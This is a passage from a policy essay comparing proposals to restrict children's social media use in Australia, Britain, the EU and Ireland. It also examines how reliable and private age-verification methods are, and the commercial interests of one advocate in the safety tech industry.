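In Teen Mode, a 14-year-old has her own account and can talk to her friends. If she starts looking at diets, the platform is less able to keep showing her diet videos. She benefits only if the company knows her age and builds the restricted version properly. Meta launched Teen Accounts on Instagram in 2024. A year later, a team led by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, judged that 30 of the 47 safety features they examined were ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputed the finding. Aiken and Davidson's version would therefore need a regulator to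 test it.

Under a ban for under-16s, a girl below that age has no account, so she gets no personalised feed and doesn't see her classmates' posts. She may still be able to watch videos without logging in. If she opens an account with a false age, the platform treats her as older and she loses the protections meant for teenagers. On her 16th birthday she gets full access all at once, without the practice that Teen Mode is supposed to provide.

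### The case for a ban, and Australia's first results

In 2018 O'Sullivan described the best reason for a ban, although he opposed banning smartphones. A child without a phone can be left out or bullied when her classmates all have one, so parents give in even when they would rather wait. A law that applies to everyone takes this pressure off parents. A ban is also easier to enforce than Teen Mode, because it is simpler to show that a 14-year-old has an account than that her feed is too personalised.

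That benefit depends on most children complying. Australia's ban took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and parents cannot waive the rule. In January 2026 the government said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is far more than the number of Australians aged 10 to 15, so it can't be a count of children who left.

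Later evidence is less encouraging. Fegert and Melchior (2026) reported in *Child safety online* that most minors in countries with blanket bans find a way around them, though some have left risky services and have more time for sport and friends. Jörg Fegert, a child psychiatrist, and Maria Melchior, a public health researcher, co-chaired the special panel that advised the European Commission. Australia's online safety regulator also found relatively easy workarounds in August, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. If most of a class is still on Snapchat, a child who obeys the law is left out, as O'Sullivan feared, and her parents can no longer choose to let her join.

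Fegert and Melchior think habits may change slowly, as attitudes to corporal punishment did in Germany and Sweden over more than a generation. Their comparison is loose, because laws against corporal punishment barred adults from hurting children, whereas a social media ban requires teenagers to give up something they want. Still, less than a year of evidence is too little to show what children who grow up with the rule will do.

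Opponents also argue that bans are unfair. In The Irish Times' *Social media exclusion unfair to children, says rapporteur* (2026), Ireland's Special Rapporteur on Child Protection said the onus should be on companies to behave ethically. France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban for under-15s. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the council found the restriction on free expression disproportionate and the privacy safeguards for age checks inadequate. Aiken and Davidson object that a choice between access and prohibition distracts from how companies design their platforms.

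The British government chose a ban less than three weeks after their article appeared. Its June 2026 plan would restrict under-16s' access to Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook and X, but not to WhatsApp or Signal, according to The Irish Times' *With the UK set to ban social media for under-16s* (2026). Exempting messaging apps spares family and school groups but also leaves open a route blackmailers can use.

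### The EU's answer

Fegert and Melchior's July 2026 report is closer to Aiken and Davidson's position than to Australia's. They recommended an EU-wide restriction for under-13s, with exceptions for education and for supervised use with parental consent. Older teenagers would use services that are "safe by default", with limits on features such as endless scrolling and recommender systems. They described 13 to 15 as a time of peak vulnerability, but wanted to limit teenagers' exposure to harm without holding back their growing independence.

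They differ from Aiken and Davidson on the burden of proof. Platforms would have to show that their services are safe before gaining access to minors, and member states could set higher age limits as a precaution. The restrictions would therefore be temporary in principle, whereas Aiken and Davidson's tiers have no end date.

The European Commission went further two months later. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on risky social networks and video-sharing platforms. The law would cover platforms with features such as profiling-based recommendations or contact with strangers. Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that in practice this means every large platform.

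At 14, the girl in Cork could have only a limited account set up by a parent. Her parents would approve new contacts and could cap their number. Aiken suggested in 2019 that legislators consider a similar measure. The girl would get at most an hour a day on each service, which her parents could shorten but not extend. At 15 she could open her own account, though design rules, such as those on profiling and endless scrolling, would protect her until she turned 18. Dreyer adds that the proposal does not change Article 8 of the GDPR. Since Ireland's digital age of consent is 16, a 15-year-old could be old enough for an account but still need a parent's consent to the data processing.

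The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). In a resolution, Parliament has already asked for a minimum age of 16, with access from 13 if parents consent (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

| Rules | Under 13 | 13 and 14 | 15 |
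|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's ban and the UK plan | No account | No account | No account |
| Aiken and Davidson | No account | Teen Mode | Teen Mode |
| Fegert and Melchior | Only with parental consent or for education | Safe services, unless a country sets a higher limit | Same as at 13 and 14 |
| European Commission | No social network account | Limited account set up by a parent | Own account |
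| European Parliament | No access | With parental consent | With parental consent |

Irish ministers started closer to the British position. When Britain announced its ban, Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, said Ireland should "follow suit" (McNally, 2026, *Ireland to consider age verification as UK moves to ban under-16s*). The next day Patrick O'Donovan, the communications minister, said Ireland reserved the right to act without the EU (The Irish Times, 2026, *Ireland ready to restrict social media for children even without EU agreement*).

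It would be difficult for Ireland to act alone. In July the Commission told France that only the EU could require platforms to enforce age limits, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe wants platforms to prove they are safe for children*. The Irish Times' *Children need EU states to agree on social media ban, says O’Donovan* (2026) reports that by September O'Donovan was urging member states to agree on a common ban. If they adopt a single age of 15, Ireland will have little room to choose 16.

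Ireland chairs the member states' negotiations until the end of December 2026, and its latest idea is a curfew. *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen* (Meineck, 2026) reports that social media and video platforms would close for at least eight consecutive hours every night to anyone who had not proved that they were over 18. The curfew would address the lost sleep that Aiken described in 2018, when she praised a British proposal to give children a break from notifications at night. But it would also lock out 17-year-olds and any adult who declined to prove their age. The Commission's proposal does not cover messaging services, so WhatsApp messages could still wake children at night.

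## How would a platform know a user's age, and can safety technology do the job?

An age limit protects children only if the platform can tell that they are children. In their joint statement to the Oireachtas children's committee in February 2018, Aiken and O'Sullivan said that self-declared age does not work, and called robust age verification "one of the most critical requirements" for children's security online. O'Sullivan drew a comparison with a bar, where saying that you are 22 doesn't get you in. They wanted Ireland's planned digital safety commissioner to develop an age verification system, and Aiken offered their help in designing it.

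They were right about self-declaration. Ofcom research from August 2024 found that 22% of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had a stated age of at least 18, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site. Some of these children may never have claimed to be adults, because a ten-year-old who says she is 13 to open an account will be 18 in the platform's records when she is 15.

### The four ideas from 2018

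Lisa Chambers, a member of the committee, asked how verification would work in practice, since few children have any ID beyond a birth certificate. According to the Oireachtas transcript, O'Sullivan made three suggestions and Aiken made one.

O'Sullivan first suggested that whoever buys a smartphone should declare its user's age in the shop and show ID as proof. The phone could then apply the right restrictions. The main attraction of checks on the device, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute in Washington (KGI, 2026), is that an online service receives only confirmation that the user is in the permitted age range. The weakness is that a child may find an unrestricted phone, or an adult to buy one for her, and checks on desktop computers are even easier to get round. Parents buy most children's phones, so O'Sullivan's scheme would depend largely on how reliable parents are.

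O'Sullivan also suggested software that estimates age from the way someone uses a device and then asks for confirmation. Social media companies now do something similar. The law firm Wiggin describes a two-step process in which users state their age and a model then infers whether they are likely to be children. Ofcom does not accept this as a highly effective check. The approach is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his evidence, because the software has to profile children to protect them from profiling, and it can't identify a child until she has used the service for a while.

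O'Sullivan's third idea was a digital certificate, perhaps from the safety commissioner, that a parent could grant to a child. The child would upload it to a platform to prove she had permission, without revealing who she was. Digital wallets now work in much the same way, although they prove the user's age rather than a parent's consent.

Aiken proposed a closed network for young children, modelled on NIPRNet, the American military's network for unclassified information. She said military devices could connect only to that network, and asked why children's devices could not connect only to a safe area. NIPRNet is less closed than she suggested, since it also gives its users controlled access to the public internet. Her idea still has an advantage for a six-year-old, because a device that reaches only approved services does not need to check anyone's age, but it would not restrict a 13-year-old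 who borrows another phone.

### How the checks work now

Britain's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks for the content most harmful to children, such as pornography. In 2025 Ofcom listed seven methods that could meet this standard for checking that a user is at least 18. The planned ban for under-16s needs a check at 16, which Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) examines. VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) explains that Ofcom judged the methods on accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness, and that only four passed. Credit card checks failed because British 16-year-olds can't have credit cards.

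| Check | How it works | What the user reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID | Software compares a passport or driving licence with a live selfie | Name, date of birth, document and face, usually to a specialist company | Some people have no document, and thieves want the data |
| Facial age estimation | Software estimates an age from a selfie without working out who the person is | A facial image, which the company can delete afterwards | Mistakes are common near the age limit |
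| Bank check | The user lets a bank confirm that she is old enough | A yes or no, without the date of birth | She needs a suitable bank account |
| Digital ID or wallet | An app holds proof of age from an earlier identity check | As little as "over 16" | Someone has to check and issue the proof first |

Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement* describes the bank method, in which the platform never sees a date of birth. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) distinguish how a system establishes age from where the check happens, which may be online, on the device or through a stored credential. This matters for privacy because a passport check can either leave a scan on a contractor's server or send only a "yes" from the user's phone.

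### How many 14-year-olds would pass?

A passport shows a user's exact date of birth, while a face scan estimates their age. ABC News in Australia reported in June 2025 that face-scanning software in a government-commissioned trial estimated school students' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases.

For the other 15%, the estimate was off by more than 18 months. If the software overestimates age as often as it underestimates it, 7.5% of students would appear more than 18 months older than they are. An average 14-year-old is fourteen and a half and would need to appear at least 18 months older to pass a check set at 16, so about 75 in every 1,000 children that age would pass.

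The calculation for other ages also requires assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. If 85% of estimates are within 18 months of the true age, the standard deviation is then just over a year.

| True age | Pass out of 1,000, if the software must say 16 | Pass out of 1,000, if it must say 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 14½ | 75 | Fewer than 1 |
| 15½ | About 320 | About 8 |
| 16½ | About 680 | 75 |
| 17½ | 925 | About 320 |

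These are illustrations, and real systems differ. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but letting children try again in different lighting would lead to more. A platform that keeps out nearly all 14- and 15-year-olds by requiring users to look 18 would still turn away most of the 16-year-olds it is supposed to admit. Those 16-year-olds need another way to prove their age, which is why Ofcom's scheme uses photo ID as the fallback.

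A limit at 13 is harder to enforce. With the same error rate, about 320 of every 1,000 children aged twelve and a half would pass, and the same number aged thirteen and a half would fail. Raising the pass mark to 15 would send most 13-year-olds to the fallback, and they are too young to hold a driving licence. Yoti, a British company that sells facial age estimation, disputes that its software works poorly on children. Its chief executive, Robin Tombs, told Biometric Update in 2024 that there was "strong evidence" it could tell whether a child was over or under 13. Ofcom moved towards the industry's view in 2025 when, according to Biometric Update, it said that checks were getting better at telling children of different ages apart. Aiken and Davidson want a "genuinely enforceable" ban on accounts for under-13s but don't say which check would enforce it.

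A mistake about a user's age does less harm under their Teen Mode than under a ban, an advantage they don't mention. In its technical assessment, KGI distinguishes checks that give users safer settings from checks that block them altogether. If the software mistakes a 16-year-old for 15, Teen Mode gives her a restricted feed, but she can still talk to her friends. Under a ban, the same mistake locks her out until she can show ID.

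### The safety tech reports

Age checks are one product of the safety tech industry, which Aiken helped the British government define. The research for the UK government's *Safer technology, safer users* (2020) ran from October 2019 to April 2020. Sam Donaldson of the consultancy Perspective Economics led the team, and Aiken and Julia Davidson gave "advisory input" as members. The team reviewed more than 80 publications, held four workshops and interviewed about 50 people from companies, charities, universities and government. It then looked for British firms whose main business was online safety and estimated their revenue from company accounts and interviews.

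The report sorted products by where they act. Some tools work across the whole internet to recognise known images of child abuse by their digital fingerprints. Platforms buy software that helps human moderators or checks ages. Other products run on a child's phone or filter a school's network, and another group detects disinformation. The team also counted safety consultants. It found 70 firms, most with fewer than ten employees. About 14% of the firms worked mainly on age checks or services designed for children.

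The government has repeated the exercise every year. The latest edition, the UK government's *UK Safety Tech Sector* (2026), came out in April.

| | 2020 report | April 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated firms | 70 | 145 |
| Annual revenue | £226 million (2019) | £704 million (2024) |
| Staff in the UK | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Outside investment in the year | £51 million (2019) | £24 million (2024) |

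The industry has tripled in size but has grown more slowly than the 2020 team hoped. Revenue had been rising by 35% a year, and the team thought it could exceed £1 billion by the mid-2020s. At that rate it would have reached £1 billion in 2024, but growth that year was 13%, and the government now expects the sector to reach that figure in 2027. The number of firms offering any age-related product fell from 66 to 60, which the analysts attribute to a few tiny companies closing. Most of the figures predate July 2025, when Britain's child safety duties took effect, so they don't measure how those duties affected demand.

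Neither report tested whether the products protect children. Revenue shows that schools, platforms and police forces are buying them. The 2020 report was also partly a plan to promote the industry, and it recommended trade missions, a trade association and more public purchasing. Although it is good evidence that a British industry exists, it tells us almost nothing about whether a given age check works.

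### Aiken's role at Paladin

Paladin Capital Group, the venture capital firm where Aiken is chief scientist for safety tech, invests in this industry. Its *Safety Tech*, an undated page that calls the 2020 government report new, describes her as a strategic adviser who "is helping us to identify opportunities in this area globally". Paladin later commissioned an American version of the study, *Towards a Safer Nation*, which Aiken and Donaldson led together. In her foreword, Aiken called investment in safety tech "imperative", and Paladin's founder wrote that it was time to invest more.

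In December 2025, Paladin Capital Group's *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025* reported that identity and age assurance had become the third-largest category of investment in safety technology, largely because of laws that require age checks. Paladin therefore stands to gain from the kind of law Aiken has called for.

In 2018 she told the Oireachtas committee that she and O'Sullivan did "this work pro bono". No evidence contradicts that, and she could do unpaid policy work while holding a commercial role elsewhere. But the remark applies only to her work at that time. Paladin released the American report in February 2022, the same month she recommended that Ireland study its own safety tech industry. In May, Paladin's founder said that he and Aiken were "actively examining" new safety technology together (Paladin Capital Group, 2022). The byline of the Teen Mode article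 lists only her university post.

Her commercial role doesn't make her wrong about age checks, which O'Sullivan supported on technical grounds and many governments now require. Most of Teen Mode wouldn't bring much business to outside suppliers either, because platforms can make changes such as switching off autoplay themselves. Her commercial interest matters most when she says that the technology is ready or that governments should support the industry. Those claims need evidence from people who don't invest in the industry, and articles that make them should disclose her interest.

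### Britain since July 2025

The largest test so far has been in Britain. RPC's *Online Safety*, a law firm's review of the first year, reports 69 million age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, a 23-fold rise. Checks can therefore run on a huge scale, but the total is little help in judging how many children they stopped, because adults have to take them too.

Children and adults also found ways round the checks. Use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a British user appear to be in another country, rose in the six months after the checks began. Within days of the July deadline, users of the chat service Discord were fooling its face scan with a video game character. Fortune (2026) described children putting on make-up to look older, and quoted a campaigner who said checks were "too often weak or easily tricked". The report she was presenting still recommended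 better checks, with children's access based on a platform's risks instead of a blanket ban.

Aiken had similarly warned the committee about parental controls in 2018. She told parents to search for "bypassing parental controls", which would bring up about a million results, and said she knew parents who slept with the router in their bedroom. She concluded that no single measure would be enough. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) concludes the same about age checks and calls for app stores, operating systems and devices to add their own protections. That would bring back something like O'Sullivan's first idea, as one layer among several.

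When critics object that users can get around age checks, the usual reply is that a check can be useful without being perfect. This is convincing for pornography, where a barrier stops a nine-year-old from coming across it by accident even if a determined 15-year-old gets past. It is less convincing for social media, because teenagers have a strong reason to keep trying: they want to be where their friends are.

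Enforcement has been uneven. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, was keeping children away from pornography.

Experience has strengthened the privacy objection. Collings and York (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argue in *The UK's New Under-16 Social Media Ban Will Cause More Harm* that the planned ban threatens privacy and free speech. Platforms must also check older users to find those under 16, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK social media ban* that many adults will have to prove their age. The documents they submit can then leak. In October 2025, Discord said that hackers had breached an outside contractor and might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of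 whom had submitted them to appeal an age decision.

O'Sullivan answered in 2018 that most parents and children don't care about anonymity and would accept checks that made the internet safer. He may be right about most of them, but a minority need anonymity, such as a gay teenager with hostile parents or an employee reporting her boss. His certificate is a better answer, because it would prove what the platform needs to know while keeping the user's name private.

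Checks also exclude people who are old enough but can't prove it. VPNLab.io says 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds, nearly one in ten, have neither a passport nor a driving licence. Older adults without documents can usually pass a face scan because they look well over 16, but 16-year-olds often can't. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*, those without photo ID will probably have to get some. Free ID would fix much of this before the ban begins in spring 2027.

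### Ireland's Code and its digital wallet

Ireland has adopted the principle that Aiken and O'Sullivan argued for. Since July 2025, Coimisiún na Meán's Online Safety Code has required video-sharing platforms that allow pornography or extreme violence to use effective age assurance. Self-declaration alone does not count as effective, but platforms can otherwise choose the method. The rule restricts access to particular kinds of content and does not require a check on everyone who opens an account. Pornhub falls outside the Code because its owner runs it from Cyprus.

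The government plans to offer an age check through its Digital Wallet, a phone app for official documents. The state already knows a citizen's date of birth, so it can send her phone a signed statement that she is over a certain age. When a platform asks, the phone passes on the statement, and the platform verifies the signature without learning her name or date of birth. If the phone uses a new proof each time, two platforms can't compare records to work out that they have the same user.

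This would protect privacy better than sending passport scans to contractors, but the wallet still depends on how the state identified her. It relies on MyGovID, the government's online login, and a verified account requires a Public Services Card. In June 2025 the Data Protection Commission fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000 because the department had no valid legal basis for the facial matching it used when issuing those cards. A child who knows her mother's PIN could also use her mother's proof of age unless the app checks the user's face or fingerprint each time.
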